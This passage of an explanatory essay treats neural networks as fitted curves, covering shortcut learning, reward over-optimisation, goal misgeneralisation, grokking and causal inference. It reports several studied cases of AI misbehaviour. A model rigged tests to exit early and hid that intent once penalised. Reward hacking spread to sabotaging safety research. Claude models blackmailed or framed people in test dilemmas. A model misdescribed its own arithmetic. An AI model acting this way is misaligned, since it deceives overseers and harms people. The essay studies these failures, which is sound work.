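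They found similar drops in models they had not trained themselves. When they reworded prompts with synonyms, GPT-4o judged the mood of short messages correctly 69% of the time for patterns it had handled well before and 36% of the time for the others. Part of this gap is expected, since they sorted the patterns by whether the model had already answered correctly. They say they don't know whether GPT-4o was trained on this data and that they didn't test reasoning models.

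Proxies can also make false statements harder to detect. When a model lacks a fact, spread-out probabilities can be a sign that it should decline to answer. But if 90% of the people with a certain surname in its training text were born in Russia, it can give "Russia" a probability of 90% as the birthplace of someone with that name who isn't in the text. The guess will usually be right, but the probability is just as high when it is wrong.

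Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested this with invented people whose surnames predicted their other details to varying degrees. As surnames became more predictive, methods for detecting hallucinations became much less reliable, and models that had been taught to say "I don't know" said it less often about unfamiliar people. Models with a billion parameters had the same problem as those with a hundred million. For real models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, the researchers measured how often the subject of a question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The models were more confident and more consistent when the two often appeared together, even if the answer was wrong. Appearing together is only a rough measure of a misleading correlation, because correct answers also tend to appear alongside their subjects.

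The test itself may contain a proxy. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions about images without supplying the images. The models kept on average 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six well-known tests, and often described images they hadn't been given. The researchers also trained a text-only model of 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the images, though it may still use them when it has them.

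Models can still take shortcuts when they write out intermediate steps. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), small models learned to solve arithmetic problems such as (a − b) × c by first working out a − b. If c is zero, the answer is zero whatever a and b are. On problems with this or a similar shortcut, the models relied less on the intermediate step they had written.

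### Would more data remove the proxies?

A common objection is that proxies are a defect of small, narrow data sets, and there is good evidence for this. Marty and colleagues' networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape when they had enough examples. In the X-ray study, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, while networks trained on only one of them scored 0.725 and 0.756. These scores are too imprecise to be conclusive, but they suggest that adding the second hospital's data helped more than it hurt, even though it introduced a strong proxy. Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data makes intended features easier to learn later, because the network has already learned part of what they require.

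Other results suggest the opposite. *When More is Less* (2023) combined chest X-rays from four public collections in many ways, for nine labels. In 43% of these settings, adding a second hospital's data lowered accuracy on the group where the model did worst, even though the test included patients from both hospitals. Balancing the data so that the hospital no longer predicted the label only sometimes solved the problem.

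Collecting data from similar places doesn't necessarily help either. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers had expected training data from a single region to contain fewer proxies, but models trained on it also did well on X-rays from the same source and poorly on others.

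These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the compression example, the grass rule lost its advantage after about a hundred exceptions, whether the data set contained 11,000 photographs or 79,000. More data of the same kind help by adding exceptions, as long as the network doesn't memorise them. Data from a new source can also add exceptions to an old proxy, but if the label is more or less common in that source than in the others, the source itself becomes a new proxy. Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that very large data sets still contain many shortcuts.

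Some proxies have almost no exceptions anywhere. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung therefore also show a tube, and a network may learn to find the tube because it is much easier to see than the collapse. A test at another hospital might not reveal this, because doctors there use the same treatment. But the network could miss the condition in emergency patients who don't have a tube yet. Adding X-rays from a thousand more hospitals would not correct the mistake unless they included enough untreated patients.

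## Does the same account explain why models pursue the wrong goals?

A network that looks for the chest tube instead of the collapsed lung can mislabel an X-ray. A network that chooses actions can pursue the wrong goal if it relies on a proxy, sometimes very competently. This can happen because the score that training increases only roughly measures what people want. It can also happen when the score is right, if the network learns to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training.

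### A reward model is another fitted curve

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer a model produces, and people can't read millions of answers. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements, usually about which of two answers is better, and fit a second network, called a reward model, to them. The reward model then scores answers in place of people. It is literally a fitted curve, with the human judgements as its examples.

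Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length. If x is the length in hundreds of words, the true quality is 8x − x², which is highest at 400 words. The judges score answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and least squares fits the line 4x + 3.3 to their scores.

| Length in words | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 12 | 11.3 |
| 300 | 15 | 15.3 |
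| 400 | 16 | 19.3 |
| 800 | 0 | 35.3 |
| 1,000 | −20 | 43.3 |

The line is never off by more than 0.7 on the answers the judges saw. But training that raises the score will make answers longer and longer, and beyond 400 words, quality falls as the score rises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as this regime, in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. Over-optimisation is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

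The seedling polynomial also failed outside its data, but the error appeared only if someone used it to predict week 5. Optimisation, by contrast, searches for the inputs where the curve is highest, including those where it is much too high.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold one.

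They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far either method had moved the model's probabilities from their starting point, they used a quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

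Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later bends down. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at about 150 answers. The gold score then falls to 0.95 at 1,000 answers and 0.66 at 60,000, although the small reward model's score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the predictions matched.

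Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Choosing answers with high scores then favours lucky noise as well as quality, so each extra point of score brings only half a point of true quality on average, but true quality keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. They give answer length as an illustration, and they had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better.

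This explanation is an inference, because the study didn't measure the distance from the training data directly, but other results fit it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues also calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total d into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh judgements, adds βd ln k to the final gold score. The fresh judgements correct the reward model in the region that the answers have moved into, just as measurements from week 5 would have corrected the polynomial.

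Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the true score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

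The gold model is itself a curve fitted to human judgements, so these experiments can't reveal errors in those judgements. Gao and colleagues mention one such case, in which a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. They used GPT-3 models, which weren't capable of manipulating the scorer, and they warn that their formulas might fail for models that are.

### Cheating on automatic tests

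Reward hacking means raising the score in a way the developers did not intend. It can happen without a learned reward model, because a program that tests code can be exact about everything it checks and still leave gaps. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and others at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned, during training on programming tasks, to make the program exit with a success code before all the tests had run. When the researchers penalised written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to cheat without writing the intention down.

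The training signal did reach the model, and it led the model to a region where the score was high but the work was bad, as in the example of answer length. The penalty on the model's reasoning created another such region.

Learning to reward hack can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on programming tasks where those hacks worked. As the model learned to use them, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said the hacks were acceptable, the model still used them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

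The reward was the same in both versions and only the accompanying text differed. That text may make a large difference to a model already fitted to human writing, in which people who cheat against instructions tend to do other bad things and people who bend the rules with permission do not. This explanation is consistent with the curve-fitting picture, but few people would have predicted from the picture alone that cheating on programming tests would spread to sabotage.

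### The agent that ran past the coin

An agent trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and others trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the monsters and obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skill but was pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

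"Get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, just as the seedling's age and the number of photographs gave the same loss, so the network learned whichever rule was easier. Exceptions made a difference here too. Moving the coin in as few as 2% of the training levels made the failure noticeably rarer.

This is shortcut learning with actions in place of labels, and the curve-fitting account explains it well. The word "goal" here describes only the result that the agent's behaviour tends towards. A rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce that behaviour without any representation of the end of the level as something to reach. We can't tell from the agent's path past the coin whether the network contains such a rule or that representation.

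### How far alignment training carries over

Developers try to prevent such failures with alignment training, which is post-training meant to make a model act as they intend. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far the effects of this training spread. They put Anthropic's Claude models into fictional dilemmas where a model could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so after further training on different examples.

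| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind, with ethical reasons in the answers | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of these | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on a broader set of automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on these audits, though it used less than a twentieth as much training text as the model in the fourth row. Anthropic's released models showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone in it. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was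 not trained on such dilemmas.

The curve-fitting picture predicts a narrow fix, because gradient descent on examples of one kind of dilemma does little to change what the model does elsewhere. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis of the original misbehaviour. Nearly all of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats, so when a model had tools and could act on its own, it fell back on patterns from pretraining, probably including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Misbehaviour was more frequent when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

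In separate experiments, the researchers therefore changed the patterns a model could fall back on by training it on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories didn't focus on blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

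The result for advice is harder to explain with this picture. An advice conversation involves a different role and no tools, so on the surface it is further from the test than a practice dilemma. If a fitted curve did best near its examples, training on the practice dilemmas should have worked better. One possible answer is that a network learns its own measure of similarity, as with faces at different angles, and that the reasons against blackmail are the same whoever is tempted. Learning those reasons lowers the loss on every example, whereas a habit of turning down one kind of offer helps only with offers of that kind.

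That answer is plausible, but it explains the result only after the fact. To predict the transfer, someone would have had to measure beforehand which situations the model treats as similar. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to agree better with its constitution, and without this step the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%, so changing the subject from the model's own dilemma to somebody else's evidently wasn't enough on its own.

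Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

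Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, he says alignment training often generalises poorly, and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found both narrow and broad effects, depending on the training examples, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. They also don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

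### Does training breed a creature with aims of its own?

People who accept that networks are fitted curves still disagree about what this implies for the risks of AI. Zack Davis, a programmer, argues in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* (2024) that the usual vocabulary misleads people. The word "training" suggests a wild animal that may turn on its owner. He uses the long name in his title instead of "neural network" to emphasize that the procedure fits a function to pairs of inputs and outputs.

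Davis is criticizing a well-known argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argues that training a system on a loss, however exact, does not make it keep trying to minimize that loss in new conditions, just as evolution selected humans for leaving descendants but did not make them pursue that aim. Davis agrees that no copy of the loss ends up inside the network, but he asks why anyone would want one there. A line fitted by least squares does not contain the idea of squared error. The loss only determines how the line responds to the data, and without data it does not favor any particular line.

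Davis supports this with a 2013 result in which a program learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. The method is less alarming than reports of a digital brain mastering video games make it sound. It built on a technique, then two decades old, that kept a table of the expected future score for every action in every situation. A table can't cover situations that vary continuously, so the researchers replaced it with a network that estimates the scores, which lets the program treat similar situations alike.

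Davis doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Suppose a system searches for actions that a network predicts will increase the balance of a bank account. If theft increases the balance, the network will correctly learn this and the system will steal. It would steal because people chose the wrong function to approximate, not because the network fit that function badly or contains a hidden agent. Davis can't rule out that an agent might arise inside a network, but he thinks people are more likely to deliberately build agents with networks as parts. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo works this way. Its programmers wrote the search and used networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions. On this view, safety depends mainly on which data and scores people choose, and on not searching so hard that the fitted measure of value becomes unreliable. Gao and colleagues' curves support that last precaution.

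Several people who replied to Davis's post objected that a function has to be computed somehow. Davis had quoted an engineer who compared believing in inner agents to insisting that a car's wheels must be made of little cars. One person agreed that cars contain no smaller cars but replied that chess is different. It is hard to play chess well without looking ahead, so a procedure that searches for functions that play well may find one that itself searches. The fitted function would then compare possible futures, and how it compares them would affect what it does in positions that never came up in training.

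A network can represent almost any function, including one that plans and pursues a goal. Anyone who concludes that a network is harmless because it is a fitted function would have to show that gradient descent rarely finds functions with dangerous properties, and Davis's post contains no such argument.

Another reply is that although a loss means nothing without data, the two together define something a network can be good at. Low loss on the training data does make a network good at those cases, but it doesn't determine how the network behaves on others. For those, people have to trust that the network's bias toward some functions over others happens to suit them. No agreed measure of simplicity predicts this bias, as the contrast between parity and protein folding shows. If a future system did something catastrophic, a defender of the curve-fitting picture could only say afterwards that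 the dangerous function had been the simpler one.

Davis is right that the comparison with breeding an animal brings in assumptions that nothing in gradient descent supports, and the bank account example shows that a system can do serious harm even if those assumptions don't hold. But his critics are right that the description doesn't rule out an inner search. CoinRun is consistent with both views. Someone who had inspected the training levels, as Davis recommends, could have foreseen the failure, but the perfect score on those levels did not reveal it.

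### The same fit with different insides

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) agree with Davis that developers control a model mainly through its data, but deny that looking at the data is enough to predict how the model will behave. Two networks can agree on every training example and differ in new conditions, just as the printed table of sums and the method of carrying digits agree only on the sums in the table. Training data shape the algorithms and representations inside a network, and these determine how it generalises, but nobody can yet reliably trace how particular data lead to particular behaviour.

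Their main argument uses a result from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to settings of the weights in the light of the data. Suppose a simple solution has a loss that is higher by g per example than that of an accurate but complex one, and a complexity that is lower by c. Leaving out smaller terms, the simple solution is the more probable one as long as

n / ln n < c / g,

where n is the number of examples. If c is 10 and g is 0.01, the simple solution stays ahead until about 9,100 examples. If g is 0.001, because the cases that separate the two are rarer, it stays ahead until about 117,000. The grass rule for recognising cows kept its advantage for much the same reason.

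For alignment, this means a model could learn a cruder version of the intended behaviour even if the intended behaviour alone has the lowest loss on the training data. Human values have many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a rule that fits most of the examples may be much simpler than the intended one.

The theorem is about Bayesian probabilities, which gradient descent need not follow. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small networks did first approach a simpler solution during training and then move to a more complex one. But there the simpler solution was the one that generalised, and the complex one memorised the examples. A preference for simplicity can therefore help or harm alignment, depending on whether the intended behaviour is the simpler one.

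One could reply that trial and error has worked well so far without a theory of what goes on inside networks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare this with early steam engines, which people improved by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety required a better understanding of heat. They concede that the necessary understanding of networks may be unattainable.

Outputs alone are also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, his team now puts more of its effort into inspecting the numbers inside a model while it works.

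## Can fitting data produce algorithms and knowledge of causes?

Nobody can fully explain how a large model computes its outputs, but researchers have examined the weights of some small networks and worked out how they compute theirs. The best-studied of these networks add numbers, using a method that nobody programmed into them.

### Learning long after memorising

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 + 7 makes 3 because the count restarts after twelve. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the kind of network that language models use, on tables of such sums and related operations, mostly on clocks with 97 hours. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 5 is next to 6, so a network could not estimate an answer from sums of nearby numbers.

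In one run the operation was division, and the network trained on half of the table. It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 steps of gradient descent, but for the first 100,000 steps it did hardly better than chance on the other half. By about a million steps it got almost all of the other half right too. Power and colleagues called this late jump "grokking". The jump is surprising because the network already fitted its training examples almost perfectly, so further training seemed to have little left to improve.

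### How a network adds 8 and 7

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a transformer added numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It had trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its method, which would also work on a twelve-hour clock, is to place each number on a circle, combine the two angles, and score every possible answer.

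Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−0.87, −0.5) for 7. Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.43 − 0.43 = 0

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

An angle with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 is 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The calculation doesn't need to subtract twelve, because going once around the circle has the same effect.

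For each candidate answer c, the network computes cos(a + b − c), which is 1 if c is right and lower otherwise. But when the right answer is 3, the neighbouring answers 2 and 4 score 0.87, which is close to 1. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, separates them from 3.

| Candidate answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
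| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 on the slowest circle and its immediate neighbours would score 0.998. The network used five faster circles. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its immediate neighbours score about −2.

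Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing frequencies from the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five made the loss much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components had been slightly harming performance. They also found that 433 of the 512 units in the middle layer closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency.

### A gradual change behind the sudden jump

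The method began to form long before the jump. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples. Over the next 8,000, it gradually switched to the trigonometric method for the training pairs, while its loss on new pairs stayed high. The jump came in the following 4,600 passes, as the network lost its memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step. The trigonometric method solves the task with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, so weight decay favours it even when both fit the examples. Their networks did not change in this way without weight decay or another regulariser. But Power and colleagues' division network made the same change after about a million steps without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause.

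Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found that linear regression and Gaussian processes can also show a late jump in test performance. The jump alone therefore doesn't show that a model has found an algorithm. Researchers look for evidence of an algorithm in the weights, but they can miss it there. Networks that multiply in clock arithmetic seemed to use a messier method than those that add, because their weights contained waves of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that researchers had been analysing them with a tool suited to addition.

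These networks turn multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a seven-hour clock, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The third power is 6 and the fifth is 5, so to multiply 6 by 5 you add 3 and 5 to get the eighth power. The powers repeat after six, so the eighth is the same as the second, which is 2. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 30 is 2 more than a multiple of 7.

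However, the task doesn't determine the method. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings could lead a network to compute the same sums by a different mechanism.

### Are exact sums beyond a continuous curve?

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, François Chollet argues that networks don't learn exact addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums written as digits, such as 4357 + 8936, becomes very accurate but keeps making occasional mistakes. He concludes that it is interpolating between sums it has seen. He attributes this to the network being a fixed chain of smooth transformations, which suits perception but not step-by-step rules such as carrying a digit.

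The clock networks are a counterexample to the general form of this argument. They are chains of the same kind, and they give exact answers to thousands of sums that were absent from their training data. Sines and cosines are smooth functions, but a network can follow a discrete rule by adding a few of them and choosing the answer with the highest score. The result is still a fitted curve, so a network can be both a fitted curve and an algorithm.

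The counterexample is narrower than it may appear because all 113 numbers occurred in training and only some of the pairs were new. Such a network has no symbol for a 114th number and can't handle longer numbers, while the schoolbook method can. Chollet's digit-by-digit sums are a harder test of whether a network has found a general rule.

Chollet also says that language models get about 70% of sums right unless they use a program to do the addition. That figure is out of date for leading models, which can now solve open problems in mathematics. Their success doesn't show what happens inside the network, since a model can write out the carrying step by step or run code. Finding out requires examining a model while it answers immediately.

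### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced which features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, led it to answer 95 when asked for 36 + 59. They published the study in 2025 in their online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread.

The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". The other dealt only with the last digits. One of its features responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and led to "ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

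When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation was wrong, because tracing the answer in that conversation showed the same two paths. The model had learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, whereas its own method of adding came from gradient descent.

The last-digit feature was also active outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the end time of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year of publication, 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

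Chollet is partly right about this model. It estimates the size of a sum with a rough curve and gets the last digit from a memorised table of single-digit sums. But that table has only a hundred entries, and by combining it with the estimate, the model can answer many more questions than it could by storing each sum. It can also use a sum as an intermediate step, as when it works out (4 + 5) × 3. The researchers don't know how it recognises that a journal reference calls for addition. Their example concerns two-digit numbers, so the study doesn't show how larger models add longer numbers.

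### Is gradient descent a search for short programs?

Findings like these have encouraged the bolder idea that deep learning works because it is a practical way of searching for short programs. The theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method from the 1960s. It predicts using every program that reproduces the data so far, and weights each n-bit program by 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. No computer can carry this out in full, but supporters think that gradient descent reaches similar results by assembling compact procedures from reusable parts.

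Some of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2020, Olah and others found a unit in one that responds to cars and traced its input to units for wheels, windows and car bodies. Those units took input from detectors for simple shapes and edges, which the network also used to recognise other things.

Researchers in program synthesis, the field that develops software for writing programs, may see this as a new name for curve fitting. A program is a function, so searching for a program that matches some examples already fits a function to them. One standard introductory exercise is to evolve a small formula that fits a curve. It also seems unsurprising that a network would share parts between tasks, since it then needs fewer weights.

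Supporters reply that it is surprising how often training produces an orderly procedure, since a network could represent almost any procedure, including a very disorganized one. Someone who fits a polynomial, by contrast, has chosen its form in advance, and nobody would call the result a discovered program.

This is a fair reply, but a short formula does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the rule. Parity, the puzzle about hidden switches, is one example, and Power and colleagues' networks provide another. They learned the rule "divide x by y if y is odd, otherwise subtract y from x", but never learned x³ + xy² + y on the same clock, even when training covered 95% of the table, although that formula takes no more room to write down.

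### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A network can also predict well without finding the compact rule behind its data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to cannonballs. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network trained only on orbits would learn Newton's law of force.

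Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further on a few examples of the force acting on a planet, reasoning that a model that already represented Newton's law would need only a few. Given 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

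In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions of the strength of the force. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search produced a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

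Othello, a board game, gave a more mixed result. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal ones. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. A network can therefore predict legal moves without representing the whole board correctly. Learning to predict moves still helped a transformer learn to judge which side had more pieces. It reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

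Vafa and colleagues also gave three leading language models of 2025 some orbits and a few of the forces, and most of the models' predictions of the other forces were poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and the models weren't told that the numbers were forces.

### Kepler's method or Newton's

The failure with orbits was partly due to the design of the experiment. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol. Before training, neighbouring positions were therefore no more alike to the network than distant ones. Even after training, its map of space was too poor for it to measure distance accurately, so it couldn't calculate a force that depends on distance.

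Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal numbers, and the force less accurately. With two positions, they could read the force more accurately than the dimensions.

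A network that sees only a planet's last two positions can't fit an ellipse to them, so it has to compute the sun's pull to predict the next position. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1 and moves from (0.98, −0.20) to (1, 0) in a time step of 0.2. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20), but it arrives at (0.98, 0.20). Gravity has pulled it 0.04 towards the sun, which is the strength of the pull, 1, times the square of the time step.

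Liu and colleagues call the network with the long history a curve-fitter and the other a physicist, but both are curves fitted to orbits. The curve-fitter made more accurate predictions because an ellipse through many points is less sensitive to noise, so the loss didn't favor Newton's method. Liu and colleagues expect Newton's method to do better in situations unlike the training data, but they didn't test this. They are probably right about some cases, such as a rocket pushing the planet off its ellipse. Reading a force from a network's internal numbers also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

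### Fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) offers a way to describe such mixed results. Freeborn accepts that networks are literally curve fitters. A network that sets negative values to zero computes a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges, and everything it has learned is in how those pieces fit together. But such a surface can follow a real pattern closely, as a map made of straight lines can follow a coast.

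For Freeborn, a system understands some property of the world if it contains a model that tracks real regularities, rather than merely memorising cases, and can use that model to make predictions. Understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict a planet's position for a short time from his tables, Kepler could derive it from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse. Freeborn argues that networks often understand in this sense, but that their understanding is fractured. They rely on many local patterns that give each other little support, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere.

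The examples fit this description to different degrees. Vafa and colleagues' network is badly fractured because it has a different law for each sample. Claude 3.5 Haiku's last-digit feature is less fractured because the model uses it for sums, timetables and references. The definition is deliberately weak and leaves out causes, so someone could accept all of it and still hold that a network has no knowledge of what would happen if somebody intervened.

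### Why observation alone can't identify a cause

That is the core of Judea Pearl's objection to curve fitting. In the 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, he used the example of a barometer, which falls before a storm. The storm is the cause, but an equation that links the two is equally true in both directions. Suppose someone records the following over a hundred days:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
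| Needle low | 20 days | 5 days |
| Needle high | 5 days | 70 days |

A storm comes on 80% of the days when the needle is low, and on 25% of all days. If approaching storms move the needle, pushing it down by hand will leave the chance of a storm at 25%. If the needle caused storms, pushing it down would raise the chance to 80%. Both accounts can match all four counts exactly, so they have the same loss on these data. Neither a longer record of the same kind nor a better curve would show which account is right.

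Pearl called it "a mathematical fact, not opinion" that we can't use associations to answer questions such as what would happen if we banned cigarettes. He is right about data of this kind if we know nothing else about how they arose. But this limit comes from the data rather than from curve fitting. If someone pushes a barometer's needle down on randomly chosen days and records the weather, the effect of pushing it is a frequency in the data, and curve fitting can estimate it like any other.

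Language models learn from text, which is full of such records. People describe experiments, repairs, medical trials and mistakes, and they say outright that barometers don't cause storms. This is why Pearl had softened his objection by 2023. A model might still only repeat the causal claims it has read, including false ones. To answer a question nobody has written about, it would have to combine what it has learned about separate causes, and training on causal statements doesn't guarantee that it can.

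Some systems also act and observe the results. A model that changes a line of code and reruns a test carries out a small experiment, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights according to the outcome. In 2018, Pearl's example of the next step for AI was a robot scientist that would plan an experiment and find new answers to scientific questions. His argument about associations does not rule out a fitted curve controlling such a robot.

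### What coping with change requires

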